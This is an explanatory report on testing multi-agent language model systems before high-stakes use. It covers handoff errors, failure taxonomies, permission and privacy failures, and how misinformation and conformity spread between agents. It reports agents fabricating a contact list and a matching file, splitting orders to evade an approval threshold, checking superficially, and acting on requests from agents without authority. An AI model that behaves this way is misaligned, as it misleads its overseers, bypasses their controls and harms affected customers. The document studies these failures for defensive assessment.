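# Assessing the reliability and safety of multi-agent language model systems before high-stakes deployment

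## What is a multi-agent language model system, and what is assessed before deployment?

A multi-agent language model system consists of two or more AI agents, with the output of one agent becoming the input of another. Each agent is a large language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software and has access to tools. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Organisations are building or trying out these systems for insurance claims, patient triage, financial analysis and the repair of telecommunications networks.

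Assessment before deployment means finding out how often a system is likely to go wrong, and how badly, before it handles real cases. Agents change one another's inputs, so an assessor has to examine the whole system in the job it will do, not just test each agent by itself. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

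### What an agent is

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces text. The harness is the software that turns some of that text into actions, such as database queries, and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold gives the model its tools, along with aids such as a memory store.

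Suppose an agent has to confirm that a storm hit a suburb of Adelaide on a given night. The model writes text that a reader would call a plan, then writes a query to a weather archive. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes either another query or an answer. This loop distinguishes an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. Workflows can also pass errors along, but their possible paths are easier to list.

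An agent can use only what its model learned in training and what is in its context, which consists of the instructions, messages and tool results that the harness supplies. Two agents running on the same model can therefore give different answers about the same case when their contexts differ.

### How agents are joined

A handoff is the passing of a result, a request or background information from one agent to another. The pattern of who receives whose output is the system's topology. A few patterns recur:

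- In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one delivered.
- An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. The workers generally have no view of the full task, so a bad division of the work affects all of them. Yang, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe a related design as common in finance, with a planner, an executor and a verifier.
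- In a debate or a vote, several agents work on the same question. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, describes a system called MedAgents in which agents with the roles of different specialists first assess a case separately, then discuss it over several rounds and converge on a decision.
- In an all-to-all arrangement, any agent can message any other. Four agents then have six possible links, against three in a chain. Ten agents have 45, against nine.

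Agents can also affect each other through shared files and memory, without exchanging messages, so a diagram of their messages alone can miss important links. This happened in 2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days searching for the list.

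### One claim, four agents

In an invented example, an insurer passes claims for food spoiled in power cuts through a chain of four agents and then to a human claims handler. The example simplifies Project Nemo, the seven-agent system described in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. A customer writes that a storm cut her power on 12 March and that she threw out food worth 250 Australian dollars.

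| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The customer's message, form and photographs | A record with policy number, postcode, date, type of loss and amount |
| Coverage | The record, plus access to the policy database | The record, marked "covered" or "not covered" |
| Weather | The record, plus access to a weather archive | The record, marked "storm confirmed" or "no storm found" |
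| Payout | The record with both findings | A recommended payment or rejection, with a summary for the handler |

Only the intake agent receives the customer's own words. Suppose it writes 21 March into the record instead of 12 March. The coverage agent correctly finds that the policy was in force on that date. The weather agent queries the archive for 21 March and correctly reports that there was no storm. The payout agent applies the rules to those findings and recommends rejection. Three of the four agents behaved as their own tests require, but the customer is about to lose a valid claim unless the handler checks her original message.

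Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in named fields, such as a claim number and an incident date, instead of writing each other free text. Software can then check every field. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a system of several agents that assess applications for commercial property insurance. The system runs such a check before an agent's output enters the data the agents share. The check catches a missing date but not a wrong date in the right format. In the same system, fixed code rather than a language model applies the strictest compliance rules, so a decision under those rules can be wrong only if an earlier step extracted the fields incorrectly, which is the kind of mistake that affected the customer in Adelaide.

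### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how to build systems that people can justifiably rely on, distinguishes the stages of such an accident. A fault is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. In this case, the fault is whatever makes the intake agent misread certain dates, and the error is the wrong date in the record. A failure occurs when the system delivers the wrong service to people outside it, as when the insurer refuses the claim. A fault can have no effect for months if no customer writes a date in a format the agent misreads. An error may also never lead to a failure, because the handler may compare the record with the form and correct it.

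Whether the wrong date counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The intake agent, judged alone, failed when it handed over the date, but for the pipeline as a whole the date is still only an error that can be caught. This matters for testing because a pipeline with few failures may contain many errors that the last reviewer happens to catch.

Faults in language models are harder to identify than faults in conventional software, which a programmer can often trace to a line of code and repair. Reid and colleagues note that a slight rewording or spelling variation can sharply change an agent's performance, and that an agent may respond differently to identical input because the model samples its output at random.

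### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is the ability to succeed at a task under given conditions. Reliability is the probability of performing correctly over a stated number of uses under stated conditions. An intake agent that reads 98 dates in 100 correctly is capable of reading dates, but if 5,000 claims arrive in the week after a storm, it will misread the date on about 100 of them.

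Even repeated trials can leave reliability uncertain. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on an agent at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. Its developers ran 13 work scenarios four times each, and in 12 of them the expected software components started every time. Four runs are better evidence than a single demonstration, but a scenario that works 90% of the time would still succeed in all four independent runs about two-thirds of the time.

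Safety concerns the harm that failures cause, so it can differ from reliability. A claims system that sends every doubtful case to a person may complete few claims by itself but harm nobody. A prescribing system that is right 999 times in 1,000 may still be unsafe if its one error is a fatal dose.

### When a use is high-stakes

The failure rate that an organisation can accept depends on what a failure does. Five properties determine how high the stakes of a use are:

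- The severity of the harm. A late payment of 250 dollars is a nuisance; a wrong dose can kill.
- Whether anyone can reverse it. An insurer can reopen a rejected claim. It cannot call back customer data that another company has already received.
- The time until somebody notices. A customer whose claim the insurer rejects will probably complain. One who receives too much money probably will not, so overpayments can go on for much longer.
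- Whether anyone can check the answer. Software can test program code automatically and quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner, and with long-range planning, where no correct answer exists for comparison.
- The number of people one error reaches. An organisation may run many copies of one agent, and a flaw then repeats in all of them. In insurance risk modelling, as *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) warns, a single agent's error can carry through the later stages into prices and into who can afford cover.

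No fixed score on these properties makes a use high-stakes, and a use can score high on one property and low on another. The food claim scores low on severity, but after a large storm one flaw can affect thousands of households. If the same chain is used in a hospital, with one agent summarising a referral, another checking for drug interactions and another drafting a prescription, a misread digit may do severe and permanent harm before a clinician notices it.

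### What assessment before deployment covers

Assessors test the whole system in its intended use, including the particular models and their instructions, the tools and permissions, the handoffs, any shared memory, the people who review the output and the mix of cases the system will receive. Testing the intake model alone might show that it reads documents well. To test the pipeline, assessors would submit a claim with an ambiguous date and observe whether the system asks the customer, refers the case to a person or recommends rejection. They would repeat this many times because a single run is weak evidence. Because a new model version can change how the agents interact, Reid and colleagues hold that any agent needs re-testing after a software update.

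Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe five ways agents break the assumptions of simple software testing. The same test can give different results when repeated. Evidence that each component works is not enough to show that the whole system works, because many failures come from how components interact. Requirements such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to specify exactly. The system's surroundings, including outside services and human responses, cannot be held constant like a test fixture. Behaviour can also drift after release as memory fills and workflows change.

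That last mismatch is why monitoring has to follow release and why it cannot replace assessment. Monitoring observes real cases, so the failures it finds affect real people. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes management dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. There is little research on how long validation results remain valid. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 dealt mainly with evaluating behaviour and 14 with validity over time. Their survey counted papers without judging their quality, so it shows only how much attention each topic has received.

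The 2025 Gradient Institute guide follows the risk-management standard ISO 31000 in separating identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how serious it is, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. Tests inform the analysis, but someone with authority over the particular use still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Developers often rely on less formal evidence than this suggests. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. They found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and that 75% of teams used expert feedback or comparisons between live versions instead of formal benchmarks. The sample over-represented the researchers' professional networks and was not limited to multi-agent systems, so the percentages are a rough guide to multi-agent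 practice.

### Who controls the agents

How much of a system an assessor can assemble for a test depends on who governs its parts. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer in the example can copy all four agents into an isolated test environment (a sandbox), run old claims through them, plant errors at the handoffs between them and read every log.

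In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. If the insurer's payout agent negotiates with a repair firm's quoting agent on a shared platform, the insurer cannot inspect or copy the quoting agent. The platform's rules may require both firms to test together. If they don't, the insurer can build stand-ins for the quoting agent, but the reliability of the results then depends on how accurately it guesses the real agent's behaviour.

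In open environments, agents interact with unknown counterparties without shared rules. The insurer can have testers play a hostile counterparty or try to bypass the limits on its own agent's tools. From this it learns how well its agent and those limits resist the attacks it thought of. It cannot test the combined system, because nobody knows in advance what that system will contain.

A deployment can change tier even if its design stays the same. A customer who lets an AI browser file her claim adds an agent that the insurer does not govern. Reid and colleagues therefore list Nemo under federated governance, among services that trusted customers or their AI browsers use on agreed terms. Customers belong to the open tier if the business cannot identify them or cannot rely on them to keep those terms.

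### How far such systems are in use

Systems of deliberately connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. After consulting insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations had many agents but rarely built them to coordinate. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, reports that three-quarters of surveyed business leaders said they were adopting agents, but few had them in meaningful production and even fewer had multi-agent systems at scale.

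Medicine has more prototypes than working installations. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) finds that healthcare studies of multi-agent systems typically ran in sandboxes, without the full integration, auditing and regulation of a hospital information system. One exception is CLARITY, which *AI Consilium* describes as a deployed system whose agents collaborate on patient routing, consultation and triage. The Hokkaido platform has run on the hospital's network since 14 September 2026, but its evaluation describes only one agent.

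Nemo went live in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars, although Allianz Australia (2026) still described it in April 2026 as "piloted in Australia". The company says that a claim takes less than five minutes to go from filing to final human review, and that overall processing time for these small claims has fallen from about seven days to less than one. These are Allianz's own figures, and they don't measure accuracy. Allianz also gives differing descriptions of the human role. It quotes an executive saying that payout decisions are never automated, but says elsewhere that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. An assessor would need to know which description matches the running system, because if people review only the rejections, a wrongly approved claim would be paid without anyone checking it.

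## How do systems of competent agents fail?

As the food claim showed, a system can reach a wrong result even when most of its agents would pass their own tests. In a component test, a tester chooses the agent's inputs, but in the running system other agents write them.

Even exact component scores don't determine how the whole system will behave. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose a system relies on two judgements, each right 80% of the time. If the task needs both to be right, the system fails in 36% of cases when their errors are independent and 20% when they always go wrong on the same cases. If one right judgement is enough, it fails in 4% of cases when the errors are independent and 20% when they always coincide. An assessor who knows only the 80% score can't tell whether the system fails in 4% of cases or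 36%.

Single agents have a related problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and concludes that agents competent at sub-skills do not reliably succeed at the whole task. In one benchmark it cites, GPT-4 had to plan trips under many constraints. It produced an acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases, though it met individual constraints far more often. Later systems that combined stronger reasoning models with external checking software reached about 65%. When an organisation gives each constraint to a different agent, the plan still has to meet all of them.

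### What 1,642 recorded runs contain

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed evidence on which failures occur. It draws on 1,642 traces (full records of a run, with its messages and tool calls) from seven open-source frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance. Although some were easy by design, such as writing a game of noughts and crosses, failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system and the benchmark.

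To build a taxonomy of failures, six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of what to expect and stopped when further reading turned up no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement comes more easily to people who have just settled the definitions together. On systems and benchmarks that had not been used to build the taxonomy, human annotators reached 0.79.

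An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, then labelled the full set. On traces that humans had also labelled, it matched 94% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% figure overstates how well the judge detects failures, because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. The judge found 77% of the failures that the humans had marked.

| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all failures found |
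|---|---|
| System design, 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); breaking the task's requirements (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); stepping outside the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents, 32% | Acting against the stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
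| Verification, 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

These shares come from the third version of the paper, and earlier versions give different ones. They also depend heavily on the sample. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of the traces, so much of the sample is programming. The models were mainly from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may fail in different proportions. Several of the modes, such as repeating steps, can also occur in an agent working alone, so the table doesn't show how much of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems comes from having several agents.

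Verification failures appeared in successful runs as well as failed ones, so some systems got the right result despite poor checking. Cemri and colleagues single out two failure modes as especially damaging, not recognizing when to stop and withholding information, because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. However, the percentages they report are consistent with about 30 runs per system, so each of those findings is based on only one or two runs.

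### What the design fixes achieved

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes closed a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. New role instructions allowed only the senior agent to close it, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%, a gain of three working programs. A different fix sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all reviews. That version reached 40.6%, five more working programs than the original, but still failed at 19 tasks. On an easier benchmark, where ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the problems, neither fix added as much as two percentage points.

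The other repair was to AG2, a framework in which a student agent and an assistant agent solved 200 mathematics exercises together. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it by less than one percentage point with the same model, which could be due to chance, but by more than four points with GPT-4o. A design fix therefore needs testing again when the model changes.

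### Failures that a task score can miss

Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure when the system did not achieve its task. A system that books the right flight but also sends the traveller's medical details to a colleague would pass. None of their 14 failure modes covers privacy or permission, so an assessor also needs lists that cover these.

The Gradient Institute has published two, based on existing research and illustrated mainly with invented examples. Neither estimates how common each failure is across deployments. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues name six failure modes for systems that one organisation controls:

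- cascading reliability failures, in which agents build on an earlier agent's error
- communication failures between agents
- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs
- conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors
- deficient theory of mind, meaning that an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do
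- mixed motives, in which agents pursue goals that conflict

The 2026 report reorganises this list. Reid and colleagues now treat monoculture and conformity as conditions that lead to one failure, false consensus, and discuss mixed motives mainly where agents belong to different organisations. They add the gradual drift of shared facts and terms away from reality, leaks of private data, and failures in the controls around the agents: nobody can trace an outcome to its cause, an agent acts without authority, human reviewers cannot keep up, or tests examine agents only one at a time.

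Two invented cases from the 2025 guide show how agents can each do their own job and still produce a bad result. In the first, a forecasting agent at a retailer predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. An inventory agent and a pricing agent both have the forecast but not each other's plans. The inventory agent orders stock on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%, and demand collapses as the consoles arrive.

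In the second case, the agents' targets conflict. One agent must keep products available, and another must keep money from being tied up in stock. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, but both agents meet their targets and would pass tests that measured only those targets.

### How a handoff goes wrong

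An agent can misread a message even when everything in it is true. In another of the guide's examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

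At other times the message leaves out something the receiver needs. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which an agent responsible for a phone service did not tell its supervisor agent the required username format. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Language models often fill such gaps themselves. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models facing incomplete requests tended to invent plausible values instead of asking.

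Structured handoffs address this problem. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who tells a company chatbot that she needs to fly to Sydney next week for a conference and stay two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, and then passes the request to a booking agent.

| Detail | Free-text handoff | Structured handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and stay | Sydney, two nights, near the venue | The same, in named fields |
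| Departure airport | Absent; the booking agent uses the airport near head office | Empty field; the booking agent asks |
| Cabin class | Absent; the booking agent chooses business class | Empty field; the booking agent asks |
| Result | An expensive ticket from the wrong airport | A booking only after the contractor has answered |

The chatbot's free-text request repeats the contractor's words accurately, so the chatbot might get full marks on a test of its summaries. The booking agent's guesses would be right for most employees, who are executives travelling from head office. The fault appears only when a request from an unusual traveller passes through both agents.

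A form can't guarantee that both agents give a field the same meaning. The substation message would pass a format check if the form had a field called "status" with "stable" as a permitted value. The designer would need separate fields for whether the substation is out of danger and whether it can carry a normal load. The risk grows between organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that a field called "deadline" or "authorised" can have different meanings on each side.

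Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective technical measures, but Cemri and colleagues doubt that communication protocols are enough, because their agents misunderstood one another even inside a single framework. They suspect that the models are poor at working out what other agents need to know. Their repairs changed prompts and workflows, so they don't show how much structured handoffs alone would have helped. The two positions are compatible for routine work, where a designer can list the necessary fields in advance. In open-ended work, nobody can list them all, so the agents' ability to ask the right question matters more.

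### No check against the user's task

Many systems check each agent's work without comparing the final result with the original request. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap. In the food claim, no step would compare the payout recommendation with the customer's message.

A verifier agent won't catch a failure if it checks the wrong thing. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed its review phases because the code compiled. Nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers often made only superficial checks, such as searching for unfinished sections, even when their prompts demanded thorough ones. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures. ChatDev's dedicated testing and review phases may explain why it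 had fewer verification failures.

### Leaked data and borrowed authority

The same agents in a multi-agent system may handle several people's cases. Developers train most language models to converse with one user at a time, and the models cannot reliably track which person may see which fact. If one agent summarises two patients' referrals in the same context, details of the first can appear in the summary of the second and be passed on at the next handoff. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions.

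Safer designs keep the data out of agents' reach, for example by giving each case its own context or by letting agents work with placeholders that a separate program replaces with real values after checking permissions. Leaks are harder to stop when agents communicate in free text, because a receiving agent can't tell whether the sender included a detail on purpose.

Permissions fail in a similar way. Suppose an intake agent that may read claims but not issue payments asks the payout agent to release 250 dollars. The payout agent has permission to pay and treats the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a problem that also occurs in conventional software. Language models are especially prone to it because their training rarely teaches them to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged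 action and giving each delegated agent only the permissions its task requires.

If an operator shuts down an agent that has started other agents, the agents it started may keep running without supervision unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. A time limit on each of them can limit how long they run if the signal fails.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

A developer can learn from a failure rate that a system needs repair, but not where. In the travel case, the contractor didn't name an airport, the chatbot passed on the incomplete request, and the booking agent guessed. Either the chatbot or the booking agent could have prevented the wrong booking by asking which airport the contractor wanted. Which agent is at fault depends on which one the designer made responsible for asking.

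Reid and colleagues give several reasons why this search fails. The record may be incomplete, because each agent's context holds only part of what happened. Even a complete record may not reveal the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step, as with the games consoles, where the loss came from two plans that were each reasonable on their own.

Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy identifies the kind of failure, but a missing fact can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the software dropped it from the conversation history. The researchers found correlations of up to 0.63 between some failure modes with similar symptoms, and they warn that an automated judge may confuse the underlying causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduces the Who&When dataset, which links failures to particular agents and to the steps where the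 errors occurred. A developer needs to know both the kind of failure and where it occurred, since a withheld fact and a dropped one call for different repairs even if they appear at the same step.

Good records make the cause of a failure easier to find. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action and handoff under an identifier unique to each running agent, and recording what the receiver inferred from each message. In the travel case, such a log would show that the departure airport first appeared in the booking agent's own reasoning. They also advise naming an accountable person in advance, because an investigation may never find a single cause.

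Buyers of commercial systems may lack the access needed to analyse failures. Cemri and colleagues tested a closed product called Manus, which succeeded at 60% of their programming tasks. They could not analyse its failures in the same way because the company did not provide full traces.

### Would better models remove these failures?

Testing each agent alone misses design faults in the connections between agents, even when those faults are ordinary. Sceptics can argue that these failures are familiar design faults made worse by weak models, and they are largely right that the faults are familiar. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that researchers described communication and coordination problems in multi-agent software decades before language models. Clear roles, required fields and permission checks are ordinary engineering.

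Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to prevent failures, and their data offer some support both for and against this. They ran two openly available models through the same programming benchmark in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. With CodeLlama-7B, the weaker model, the judge found 1,381 failures in 200 runs. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it found 506, which is 63% fewer.

The results for one failure, not recognising when to stop, show how much depends on the combination:

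| Runs with this failure, out of 100 | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 97 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 94 | 3 |

Switching from CodeLlama to the better model, Qwen, made almost no difference to the failure in ChatDev, and MetaGPT's design reduced it only modestly when the model was CodeLlama. Using Qwen in MetaGPT nearly eliminated it. Verification improved much less. In MetaGPT, the judge found it missing or incomplete in 55 runs with CodeLlama and 51 with Qwen.

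Beaumaster and Schrater tested how well newer language models infer what teammates want or know, in games and task-assignment exercises. From GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, the error rate fell from 32% to 11%, but the chance that all three observers misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. With independent errors, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Individual agents improved much more than the team's ability to cover for a mistake. The study is a preprint and its tasks are far from insurance or medicine, so the figures don't transfer directly. It also found the opposite problem, where an accuracy threshold rejected systems that would have helped.

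Better models will probably misread fewer messages and ask more of the right questions, but they can still fail when they lack information. Even a highly capable payout agent can't tell from the wording of a request whether the sender was entitled to make it. The agent needs a current record of permissions, and software that blocks the payment when the record doesn't allow it.

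## How does false information spread between agents?

The wrong date in the food claim began as a misreading. False information can also come from a web page, a document in the company's own database or a faulty tool. A language model can invent it, and a hostile outsider can plant it. All of this is misinformation, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

An agent that receives a false claim often has no good way to judge it. A handoff is text, so "storm on 21 March" looks the same whether the sender copied the date from an archive, misread it or made it up. The receiver may not have the original document, and its instructions are usually to build on what it receives. Developers also train language models to be agreeable towards users. Reid and colleagues connect this training with conformity among agents, in which each agent moves towards the answer the others seem to favour.

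Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose one agent finds the wrong storm date on a web page and writes it in a note. A second agent cites the note in its report. A third finds the date in both the note and the report and treats it as confirmed, although both came from the same web page.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents judged a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four started with the right answer and three with the wrong one, all with stated confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. Three rounds later, the group had settled on the wrong answer. One agent that had changed its answer put its confidence at 0.80, and another justified the answer with "convergent explanations", although the discussion had added little evidence.

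### What a false passage does to one agent

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems in which no agent tries to deceive the others but some have read something false. They took 1,142 questions from three existing test sets. Some ask which word fits a gap in a sentence, some ask whether most people would find an act ethical, and others are factual questions that take several steps to answer. For each question, the model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plain false statement that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. The resulting dataset, MINT, contains 10,278 passages.

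Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, three openly available models, answered the questions with and without these passages. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, or 12 to 43 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Irrelevant or empty passages typically lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, so distraction explains little of the loss. Style also made little difference. A sober false statement misleads a model about as much as a conspiracy theory does, so a filter that looks for sensational wording would miss much of the harm.

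An agent can also accept a claim that it has the knowledge to reject. Becker and colleagues cite digital forensics work in which Trivedi showed language models an examiner's conclusion that rested on an unsupported premise about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed the conclusion despite having the knowledge to challenge it.

### Dilution and correction

When a group with one misinformed agent gets the right answer, the other agents may have outvoted that agent (dilution), or the discussion may have led it to change its answer (correction). The group's score alone doesn't show which happened.

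Suppose three agents have to decide whether a storm hit the customer's suburb, and some of them have read a web page with a false date. In this invented example, an agent that hasn't read the page is right 90% of the time, an agent that has read it is right 30% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent.

| Agents that read the false page | Right after a vote without discussion | Right after a discussion | Effect of the discussion |
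|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% | None |
| One | 86% | 80% | 6 points worse |
| Two | 47% | 65% | 18 points better |
| Three | 22% | 35% | 13 points better |

When one of the three agents is misinformed, the other two are both right in 81% of cases, which is enough to decide the vote. In another 18%, only one of them is right, and the misinformed agent supplies the second right vote 30% of the time, which adds about 5 points. A vote without discussion would therefore be right in about 86% of cases, compared with 80% after discussion. A tester who knew only that the misinformed agent scores 30% alone and that the group scores 80% might wrongly conclude that discussion had corrected the error.

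The vote without discussion is an exposure-matched baseline. It has the same number of agents as the debate, and the same number of them have the false information, but they don't communicate, so any difference between the two scores is due to the discussion. This example calculates the baseline from individual scores, but an assessor has to measure it because real agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes.

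### What discussion added

Becker and colleagues ran debates on 395 questions, each paired with a false passage that two language models had judged to point to a wrong answer. Three copies of one model discussed each question, and none, one, two or all three of them had the passage. In some debates, the agents spoke for three turns and then voted anonymously, with up to two more turns to break a tie. In others, under a rule the researchers call consensus, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. For the baseline, the same model answered three times separately, and the majority answer counted.

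With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline. On the ethics questions it was worse for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 under voting. With two or three misinformed agents, debate recovered up to 0.24 under voting and up to 0.29 under consensus. It helped GLM and GPT-OSS on every task, but it helped Llama only on some and left it slightly below the baseline on the gap-filling task. Even after debate, three misinformed agents scored 0.16 to 0.45 below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

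Without misinformation, debate did not differ significantly from the baseline in 16 of 18 comparisons. This fits earlier work by Choi and colleagues, who found that debating was about as accurate as answering independently when the agents' answers were combined in the same way (summarised in *Minority Sentinel*, 2026).

Becker and colleagues used two further measures to trace how the false answer spread. The first, injection success, is the share of debates in which the misinformed agent gives the intended wrong answer in its first turn. It ranged from 30% to 64%, so many agents resisted the passage from the start. The second, the adoption rate, is the probability that an agent that has not read the passage will switch to a given speaker's answer in the turn after disagreeing with that speaker.

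Measured this way, misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other dissenters. They had more influence because they disagreed with a given peer more often, in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for agents without the passage. A group that hears the same objection often enough will sometimes give in to it.

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. One likely reason is that the instructions told each agent to improve the current solution, which was the last speaker's draft when the next turn began. Under the consensus rule, a misinformed last speaker could also decide the outcome directly. Voting therefore beat consensus on the ethics questions for every model when one agent was misinformed, but consensus did as well or better when three were. A developer choosing between the two rules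 needs some idea of how many agents are likely to share the same false information.

### A warning in one sentence

Becker and colleagues then added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling agents to verify it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 under voting and 0.28 under consensus. When the passage was true or absent, the warning caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy under voting. When only one agent had the false passage, the gains were smaller and appeared only where the other two didn't already outvote it.

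A separate verifier agent cost more and did worse. It read the finished discussion and listed unsupported claims before the vote. Its list changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never improved accuracy, and it made two of the models less accurate on the ethics questions. The agents had already stated their solutions by the time the verifier reported.

The warning is easy to add, so there is a good case for trying it. But it depends on the agent being able to check the claim against something. A model may know enough to doubt a false statement about history, but it can't know from its training when one customer's power went out.

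Several features of the experiment limit how far its numbers apply. The debates used only the passages that misled models most effectively. On the two tasks with two answer choices, the other passages did between a seventh and a third as much damage to a single agent. All agents in a debate were copies of one model and always spoke in the same order, and the false passages were machine-written. Two of the three tested models were also the judges that selected the passages. Comparing debate with the baseline is more informative than the size of any one loss, because both used the same passages.

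### When agreement becomes evidence

Agreement among peers can be enough on its own to change an agent's answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and asked again. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Unanimity had a much smaller effect when the peers were correct, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

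The questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of this gap. The results also varied widely by model. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B changed 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B changed only 18.4%.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found much less conformity. Across 12 open models and nine tasks, when seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models followed them in 13.3% of trials. The two experiments used different models and prompts and counted conformity differently, so neither percentage is a general rate.

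Soffer and colleagues also varied which group the peers belonged to. Group membership was unrelated to who was right, but conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another, even if the groups were just "Blue" and "Green".

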